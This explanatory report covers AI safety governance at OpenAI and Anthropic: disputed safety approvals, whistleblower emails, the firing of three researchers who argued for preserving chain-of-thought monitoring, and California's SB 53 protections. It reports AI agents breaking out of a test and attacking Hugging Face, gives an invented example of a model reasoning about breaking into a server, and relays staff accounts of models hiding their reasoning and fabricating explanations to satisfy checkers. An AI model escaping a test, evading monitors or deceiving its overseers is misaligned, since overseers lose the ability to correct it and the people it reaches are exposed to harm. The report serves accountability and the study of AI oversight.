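| Remembers past conversations | Approved | 5 December | Users can delete the memory |
| Searches the web | Not approved | 5 December | Testers obtained instructions for weapons |
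| Sends emails for the user | Not yet reviewed | None | Test results due in January |

The chief executive tells the directors, "The safety board has been through the new features and we're in good shape." He may sincerely believe this, but directors who hear only that sentence will probably think all three features can launch. If they have the table, they can ask why he thinks the company is in good shape when testers got instructions for weapons.

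To prove afterwards that the chief executive had misled anyone, an investigator would need to compare the list of approvals with reasonably full minutes of what he said at the meeting. If the minutes contained only the words "Update on product safety", he and the directors could dispute whether he had mentioned the problem with web search.

Exemptions need the same treatment. If a company's lawyers decide that a model can skip review, one of them should sign a note giving the reason, and the safety board should receive a copy. Under that rule, Murati could have asked Altman for the note. Without it, an executive can say that a lawyer agreed, and the lack of a note isn't evidence to the contrary because nobody was expected to write one.

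In December 2023, within weeks of Altman's return, OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group that would review safety reports and send them to the company's leaders and directors at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. The leaders would make the decisions, but the directors could reverse them. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board to oversee major releases (OpenAI, 2025). Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said this would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter.

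Sending reports to everyone at once directly addresses the dispute over the three GPT-4 features, because directors no longer have to wait for the chief executive's summary. It helps much less with a case like the one in India, since there may be no report to send if a partner tests a model without asking anybody. Directors would discover such a test only by comparing the approvals with a list of every model that outsiders were using.

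One former researcher said that Altman had a habit of building structures that looked constraining "on paper" and later manoeuvring around them, according to IBTimes UK. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests a way to test the new rules. For each release, an outside reviewer could check whether the directors received the report before the launch.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's most detailed public answer to the doubts about Altman is a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. A special committee of directors commissioned the review after his return. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it said WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and in Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Altman rejoined the board.

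WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", according to OpenAI's announcement (The Japan Times, 2024). It found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). The directors had not realised how far the dismissal would destabilise the company, WilmerHale concluded, and had not let Altman answer their concerns before dismissing him.

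WilmerHale's published conclusions do not contradict the three allegations, because they explain why the directors acted without settling whether Altman's statements about approvals were accurate. A director who learned that the chief executive had wrongly claimed approval for a feature might think the feature harmless and still stop trusting him. She would then be acting from a loss of trust, as WilmerHale concluded, even though the claim of approval was false.

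WilmerHale may have examined those statements, but OpenAI never released a written report, according to Techzine's summary of The New Yorker's reporting. Six people involved in the review told The New Yorker that the review appeared designed to limit transparency. Before it ended, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* said it was unclear whether the firm would write a report. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that companies like to use law firms for such work because legal privilege protects the findings, and that publicising them is generally not in a company's interest.

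Outsiders have no proof that a written report exists. If WilmerHale wrote one, OpenAI could publish it, or a court could consider whether privilege covers it. If the lawyers gave their findings only orally, there is no report to publish, and anyone checking the conclusions would have to start again from the interview notes and the 30,000 documents. In both cases, the public has only OpenAI's account of a review that OpenAI commissioned, and cannot know whether that account omits an important qualification.

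### What the Musk trial decided

Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit structure. He runs a rival, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Altman's truthfulness became a central issue in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reminded the jury that several witnesses had questioned it. "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," he said, in a closing argument quoted by The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Molo also pointed out that Altman had not given an unqualified yes when asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, and said Musk had wanted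 to control OpenAI himself, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When The Verge asked Altman why the old board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found for OpenAI because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The verdict did not depend on whether they believed Altman, since they did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

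The court therefore did not decide whether Altman misreported a safety approval, whether Microsoft broke the rules in India, or whether any OpenAI model was unsafe. The verdict does not clear him of these allegations, and Murati's testimony is not a finding against him.

### How litigation exposed internal records

Private messages and sworn testimony obtained through the court gave the public far more information than the directors' brief statement in 2023. Field describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours as they discussed whether he could return. She also describes a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022, and apparently shared with him, about constant changes of priority and pressure to reach $100 million in revenue. The list does not establish anything about safety approvals, but it shows that Murati was criticising his management more than a year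 before his dismissal, so she did not invent that criticism for the trial.

Sutskever sent his memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. If that email had been the only copy, the court would have had only the participants' memories of what he wrote. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Sutskever's lawyers had kept a copy of a second memo, about Brockman. Together, the two memos ran to about 70 pages, according to The New Yorker.

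Sutskever and Toner remember that weekend differently. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive than he was of a proposed merger with Anthropic, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly called this part of his deposition false. Both were directors when the board discussed the proposal, less than two years before he testified.

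The process was also slow. Altman allegedly misreported the GPT-4 approvals in the winter of 2022, and Murati's testimony became public in May 2026, more than three years later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so nobody could use the evidence to delay either model.

The evidence that became public depended on what the parties wanted. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove a claim about a nonprofit, so they had reason to seek evidence about money, control and Altman's honesty. They had less reason to request a complete list of the safety board's decisions, which would have been more useful for investigating the three episodes. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about the dismissal were irrelevant to the case. OpenAI's lawyer replied that a magistrate judge had already ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Under a different ruling, much of this evidence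 might have stayed private.

A document can stay private even when its existence is widely known. When Molo asked about the memo on Brockman, Sutskever's lawyer answered that Musk's side had never requested it. Molo disagreed and said he would take it to the court. OpenAI's lawyer complained that Musk's team had highlighted passages in many of the exhibits before showing them to the witness.

If Musk and OpenAI had settled before the trial, the public might never have seen Murati's deposition. Musk has vowed to appeal (PBS, 2026). But appeal courts normally rely on the evidence already in the case, so an appeal about a missed deadline is unlikely to make the safety board's files public.

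## Security warnings and the dismissal of three researchers at OpenAI in 2026

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

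The New York Times revealed the emails on 29 September. Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. No press account names the two employees or connects them with the three researchers. The evidence in the two cases is also very different.

### The emails about monitoring

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman wrote the Times article, which The Straits Times reprinted. They had seen messages in which the employees raised the worry, so there is little doubt about the warning itself. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from unnamed workers who had no permission to speak publicly. These workers may be right about their own tests but not know what other teams did.

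Contrary to the headline, the employees did receive a reply, but it didn't answer their question about monitoring. An executive who thought the monitoring adequate could have listed what was already in place, or, if she knew of a gap, written that she accepted the risk until the release. Either reply would have given a later investigator something to check.

The Times also spoke to independent security researchers who had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. Other flaws would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. According to Business Standard, which reprinted the article, the researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. If the AI-generated summary in The Straits Times is accurate, OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues. That reply does not explain what the executives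 did about the two emails.

Nobody has published what measures the employees wanted, so we can't conclude that they would have prevented the July attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI's new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed the incident. So some kinds of monitoring can give warning of such an attack. But in the replay OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, and a real warning helps only if somebody reads it and stops the test. The two employees may also have wanted quite different monitoring.

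OpenAI could have disclosed the emails before the press did. On 31 August it answered a letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, without mentioning the emails. Casar and other lawmakers later complained about the omission. Whether OpenAI was concealing the warnings depends on what Casar had asked and whether the person who drafted the answer knew about them.

### An objection to models that write down less

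The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, objected to a possible change in how OpenAI designs its models. Since late 2024 the company has offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and staff or another program can read it to see what the model is doing.

Suppose a model taking a test writes, "The answers may be on that other server. I'll try to get in." A monitor that reads this can stop the model before it acts. If the model instead reasons internally, in numbers that nobody knows how to read, the monitor can detect the plan only from the break-in.

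Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, written before they joined OpenAI, arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how agents make decisions. Wang co-authored it with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Journal's later and longer investigation. That investigation is also the main source for what followed.

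In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. These models might be more capable, so a company that gave them up alone could fall behind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that all companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

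RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Korbak says he repeatedly raised the same concern. He also complained inside OpenAI that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would not get enough access for its inquiry into the July attack. Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down, and in July she and more than a thousand other staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this.

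None of the three claims that anyone reworded or deleted these objections. Balesni says his proposal reached the top of the company as he wrote it. OpenAI's research leaders have since said they agree that the ability to monitor advanced models needs protection, and that this requires an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI. Their answer leaves open what OpenAI would do if a rival adopted the less readable design first.

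### From a press leak to three dismissals

The Journal's investigation and the shorter news reports of October give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Balesni sends his proposal to Greenblatt. Korbak works with METR, which has brought in Greenblatt as a contractor |
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's new Astra model uses a technique that makes it more powerful but reveals less of its thinking |
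| Later in September | OpenAI tells staff that it is investigating the leak. Security officers ask the three to unlock their personal phones |
| A week after that | OpenAI fires the three in simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals |
| 7 October | In a memo to staff, a research leader responds to a letter from the three |
| 8 October | The three publish the letter |
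| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Sam Altman, the chief executive |

Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI could not have found those messages on its servers, because Signal keeps readable copies only on the participants' phones. On the phones, the security officers saw that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

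Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies that he gave The Information anything confidential. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers also deny being the source. Even if all these denials are true, a researcher could still have told Greenblatt something he was not entitled to know, and Greenblatt could have kept it to himself.

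Companies do have reason to guard this kind of information. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them, citing a high risk of leaks.

### Two accounts of each dismissal

OpenAI has given the same public explanation for all three dismissals. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, it described violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies firing them or anyone else for raising concerns.

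The researchers say they never received a written explanation. What they report hearing in person differs from one to the next:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault | Nobody had approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
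| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | Same comment on Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

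In Korbak's case, the dispute may partly be about the meaning of "mishandling". METR had put Greenblatt on the inquiry, so Korbak was allowed to tell him some things on OpenAI's own chat system. If Korbak sent the same facts over Signal, nobody would have learned them without permission, but OpenAI would have lost control of a copy. Korbak could then honestly deny leaking while OpenAI honestly said that he broke a rule. This is only a possibility, since neither side has described the messages.

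Balesni's defence depends on the scope of his permission. A manager who writes "fine to talk to Ryan about the proposal" has not approved a conversation about Astra's design. Comparing the written approval with the version of the proposal he sent would show whether he stayed within that scope.

Wang's dismissal is the hardest to understand from the public statements. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it did not, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. OpenAI's first statement mentioned policies on "accessing and handling" information, which might have referred to her. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The remaining explanation is something Wang did with the information, but she says she shared it with nobody, and OpenAI has not said what else she did.

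OpenAI also promised on 9 October to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, the company fired someone who had immediately reported her own mistake, and other employees who open the wrong email may decide not to report it.

### What would settle the dispute

A company that has investigated thoroughly should normally have written findings that list what each person did, when, and which policy it broke. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which is a sensible reason not to publish the findings but does not explain withholding them from the three researchers. KJZZ reported that Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to the three of them, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". OpenAI may have stayed silent because lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing before a likely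 lawsuit.

The wording and date of the rule also matter. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still making up its procedures. A June policy requiring staff to use only approved apps when communicating with outside evaluators would strongly support OpenAI, at least against Korbak, while one written in September, after the conversations, would support the researchers. The three have asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

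Investigators could also compare the three with colleagues who did the same things. OpenAI's security team questioned other employees besides Korbak, Balesni and Wang. For example, if investigators found that the three and five colleagues had all had disappearing chats with outsiders, but that the five had never criticised the company and had kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why the three's conduct was worse. It might have a good answer, such as that only these three had sent technical details.

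A rougher comparison is OpenAI's firing of two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. OpenAI fired them for allegedly leaking information, again after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. This suggests that OpenAI had punished suspected leaks severely before 2026. But Aschenbrenner had taken security concerns to the board and says the stated reason was a pretext, so his case cannot show how OpenAI treats leakers who have not complained. His case also differs from the 2026 dismissals in that he says the company told him explicitly which action led to his firing, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

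Timing is often good evidence of retaliation, but the timing of these dismissals fits both accounts. They followed both months of objections and a leak inquiry that began only after a press report. All three researchers had been outspoken in public while working at OpenAI. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. It would be odd for a company that could not bear criticism to tolerate these posts. But METR's report on the July attack had just caused national alarm, which might have made executives less patient with staff who wanted more outside scrutiny.

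The most useful evidence would be the date when someone at OpenAI first proposed firing each researcher. If a manager suggested it before the security officers had looked at the phones, what the officers found on them can't have been the original reason. The simultaneous meetings also need explaining, because Wang's alleged offence had nothing to do with Signal or METR. One inquiry can uncover unrelated breaches, but a company that wanted to get rid of three critics might also search for a different fault in each.

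Lawmakers have asked for some of this evidence. Casar and 19 other House Democrats signed a letter dated 29 October that contains 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them, Constantin reports. They also asked whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, unlike a subpoena. By late November, no public reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers was known.

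### Disappearing messages

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI leaders cited Signal's disappearing messages setting as a reason for firing them. The setting deletes each message from both phones after a set time. Korbak calls it a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

Researchers have good reason to use disappearing messages. A thief or hacker who gets into a researcher's phone can read a year of saved conversations but perhaps only a day of disappearing ones. Someone discussing a model's weaknesses has more reason than most people to keep that archive small. Executives use disappearing messages too. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

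A company investigating a leak will still find the setting suspicious, because a leaker would want it too. How suspicious it should be depends on how many innocent people use it. In an invented example, investigators examine 100 employees, of whom 10 have leaked secrets, and 9 of the 10 leakers use disappearing messages:

| Innocent employees who use disappearing messages | All users | Share of users who are leakers |
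|---|---|---|
| 54 of 90 | 63 | 14% |
| 9 of 90 | 18 | 50% |

If Korbak is right about Silicon Valley, OpenAI's position is closer to the first row, and the setting alone is very weak evidence that someone leaked. Investigators could have estimated the true figure by checking how many staff unconnected to the leak used the same setting.

OpenAI might also object to the setting for a reason it has not publicly given. Korbak was helping with an inquiry into an attack on another company, which could easily lead to lawsuits and official investigations. American courts expect a company that foresees a lawsuit to keep relevant records. A message about the inquiry could be relevant even if it contained no secrets, and deleting it would be a record-keeping fault whether or not anyone leaked.

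The deletion also hurts the person who sent the messages. If Korbak used Signal only to arrange calls and explain file formats, the saved chat would have quickly cleared him. Without it he can't disprove the accusation, and Greenblatt can't supply a copy unless one of them took screenshots. OpenAI has lost the same evidence, but an American employer can usually dismiss someone without proving misconduct, so the loss hurts the employee more.

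The loss of the messages may affect other people too. Korbak thought METR was getting too little access, and his conversations with the people doing the inquiry might have shown what they asked for and never received. A company and an evaluator could prevent such a loss by agreeing on an encrypted channel at the start and leaving a sealed copy of the messages with someone both trust until the inquiry ends. The messages would stay private, but either side could ask to have the copy opened in a dispute.

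### Fear among colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns, and had said so to him and the other two. In their letter, the three blamed this fear on what OpenAI had said about the dismissals inside and outside the company. Wang wrote that the lesson for everyone still at the company was that they "could be next, without being told why".

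This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, but a frightened employee is unlikely to confirm it publicly under her own name. When thezvi wrote about the case, he noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented, while most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers. The silence could reflect fear, loyalty, legal advice or a lack of information, so it does little to confirm Korbak's claim.

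Pamela Mishkin, one of the former OpenAI employees who did speak, said that embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer) depend on safety researchers having clear lines of trust with both executives and the evaluators. She has a point, because evaluators cannot ask for test results they don't know exist, and they often learn of them from staff. If employees answer only the questions their managers have approved, evaluators may miss the important document even if they receive every one they request.

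OpenAI's research leaders answered that debates there are "often spirited and highly critical". One of them told staff in the memo of 7 October that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to go ahead with embedding outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and keep up an open dialogue with other safety researchers. The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI would express such support whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company can restore confidence only by making a sacrifice, such as visibly letting people criticise it without damage to their careers.

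Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. This was the researchers' worst fear about outside access, and it had not come true by late October. The company had by then announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company. Written rules on outside contact would be a better test of the effect on ordinary staff, and Korbak was still calling for them that month.

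### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, after the three dismissals, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led the writing of its safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express.

He mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. There is a serious argument for this practice, because no laboratory test covers everything that millions of users will try, and a small fault found early may teach a company how to prevent a larger one. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". He thinks the method stops working as models become more powerful, because a company cannot learn from a mistake it cannot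 reverse.

Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in enough backups that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes both proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the older industries learned many of their rules from fatal accidents. This complicates the comparison, but it also supports Robinson's case, because he does not want the AI industry to learn the same way.

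Robinson saw 12 safety reports through to publication, so he might well have known if a manager had removed an unwelcome result from one of them. Press accounts of the essay mention no such accusation. He describes a company that rushes from one launch to the next and is too optimistic about solving problems as they arise, which could lead to a bad decision even if every report was accurate. He also thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change that culture from inside.

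OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The two employees who emailed executives had also complained about monitoring, but nobody has shown that their warning led to the improvements.

### The November interviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

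On 24 November, Axios published an article by Mills in which staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models were safe to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some of the sources described internal models that concealed how they reached an answer or made up explanations to satisfy the people checking them. These sources also said that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

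Korbak and Balesni had worried about models that write down too little of their reasoning. In November, the staff described a different obstacle to seeing that reasoning, which is that a model can write a long explanation that is false. Preserving the chain of thought would help with the first problem but might not solve the second.

The sources disagreed about whether to pause training. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* also describes a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast to go. That split may be less sharp than it sounds, because two days before the article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had argued for limiting the most powerful systems until someone finds a reliable way to control them.

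Employees also told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. The employees remain unnamed, and IBTimes UK found no answer from executives to this charge. On safety in general, both companies cited delays they had accepted. Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, to strengthen its safeguards. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already described pausing some training and delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

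Such a delay costs a company money, so it is better evidence than a promise, but the employees' fear could still be justified. OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the article appeared, and neither company announced a general halt. To find out whether the objections changed anything, an outsider would need to compare what staff recommended for each model with what the company did.

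More than two dozen sources were willing to be interviewed eight weeks after OpenAI's dismissals, so any silence the dismissals caused was far from complete. But the sources spoke anonymously to a reporter, and some worked at or knew about Anthropic, where the dismissals may have mattered less. An employee who has become afraid to object under her own name may still tell a journalist, and her company then loses the chance to ask her what she saw.

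## What California's SB 53 and other laws protect

California's whistleblower law for AI developers, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), protects only some employees and only some of their reports to managers and officials. It does not protect employees who speak to a reporter, as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic did for Axios in November. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

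SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage the worst risks of their models. It also adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code that forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting those risks.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's online copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), also lists extra duties for "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

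Inside those companies, the Labor Code chapter protects an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing injury, death or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone.
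- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The statute very likely counts a researcher who tests models for hacking ability as a covered employee, but not a designer of the chat window. It gives no guidance on people in between, such as engineers who run the servers or lawyers who read the safety reports.

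A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fault that injured one person in each of 60 separate incidents would not count, nor would a fall in the company's share price.

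An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief. She must believe her information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the publication rules in the first part of SB 53.

The second ground is often easier to use. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. A company that breaks one of these rules also breaks state law, so a covered employee can report the breach without showing that anyone might have died. The employee's protection depends partly on how much the company has promised. The company can withdraw a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

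SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The last category can exclude even a compliance officer with full power to investigate, because an officer who is not responsible for critical safety incidents is not a covered employee. An engineer who raises a concern with such an officer would be safer also telling their own manager. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public but is not on the list.

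### What a company must do with a report

A large developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, because the employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach. The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. OpenAI's January policy promises only to tell the person who reported when a safety review has ended.

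At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a disclosure accuses. In the invented case of the engineer whose model solved 19 tasks, the directors saw only a slide reading "No blocking issues". Her message in the team's chat would not have triggered the duty to share. If she had instead used the anonymous channel and described the gap as a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, her report should have reached the directors within three months, though possibly after the model's release. The statute doesn't say whether a summary would be enough, although "disclosures and responses" sounds more like the documents themselves.

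From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual anonymised totals of the employee reports it has reviewed. These will be the first official figures on safety objections at AI developers, but they will omit anything staff reported only to a manager. The employee reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

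A numerical example shows how this favours the employee, although judges don't decide cases by percentages. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the report contributed to a dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee wins because she has met her standard of proof and the company has not met its higher one. If the company only had to meet the ordinary standard, it would win.

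This rule could matter in a dispute over motive, such as the one about OpenAI's October dismissals. The researchers would first have to identify a report that SB 53 protects, and a general plea to slow down the industry probably isn't one.

A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, it must consider the chilling effect on other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the employer may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to other breaches, such as failing to publish a required document.

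### One warning to three recipients

In an invented case, an engineer who runs hacking tests at a large developer in San Francisco finds that the test environment, which should be sealed off, has a working route to the internet. The logs show that the model has tried it twice. She thinks the model could get out and disable a hospital network. In its published framework, the company promises to isolate such tests. She tells her manager on Monday, the state attorney general on Wednesday and an outside evaluator on Friday.

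| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect her? | A fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Her job is to maintain the office network |
| State attorney general | Yes | She sends the same letter to a newspaper |
| Outside evaluator | No | The evaluator is a federal agency |

On Monday she can rely on both grounds, the danger and the broken promise. If the model were too weak to do more than $2 million of damage, only the second ground would apply. If the framework also did not cover isolation, she would probably have no protection under SB 53, however badly the company had set up the test.

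On Wednesday the same reasoning applies. SB 53 does not require her to tell her manager first or to wait for an answer.

On Friday she talks to the evaluator, who is not on SB 53's list of recipients. If the company gave her permission, she has broken no rule by doing so. But permission does not make the conversation a protected disclosure, so SB 53 would not help her if the company later punished her for it.

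If the company fires her the following week and blames Friday's message, she could still argue that one of her earlier reports, Monday's warning or Wednesday's letter, contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the message alone. Its case would be stronger if it had previously fired someone who sent a similar message but had never complained. An engineer who had contacted only the evaluator could not make her argument.

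### Contractors, other staff and smaller harms

SB 53 protects employees, so it would not cover a self-employed tester who found the same open route to the internet. Employees outside risk roles can instead rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. It protects employees in any job who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks state or federal law.

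The engineer who maintains the office network could therefore report the breach of the framework. If the company had made no promise about isolation, she would have to find some other law it had broken.

| Reporter | Breach of law | Catastrophic danger, no breach | Smaller danger, no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in a risk role | SB 53, section 1102.5 or both | SB 53 | Neither |
| Any other employee | Section 1102.5 | Neither | Neither |
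| Independent contractor | Neither, as a rule | Neither | Neither |

Many of the documented objections belong in the right-hand column. Shane Jones's complaint about offensive pictures involved no risk of mass death, although his separate complaint to the Federal Trade Commission alleged misleading advertising, which can be illegal. He also worked for a company based in Washington state. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a more recent case. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot can be grave without meeting SB 53's definition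 of catastrophe, so she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a breach of some other law.

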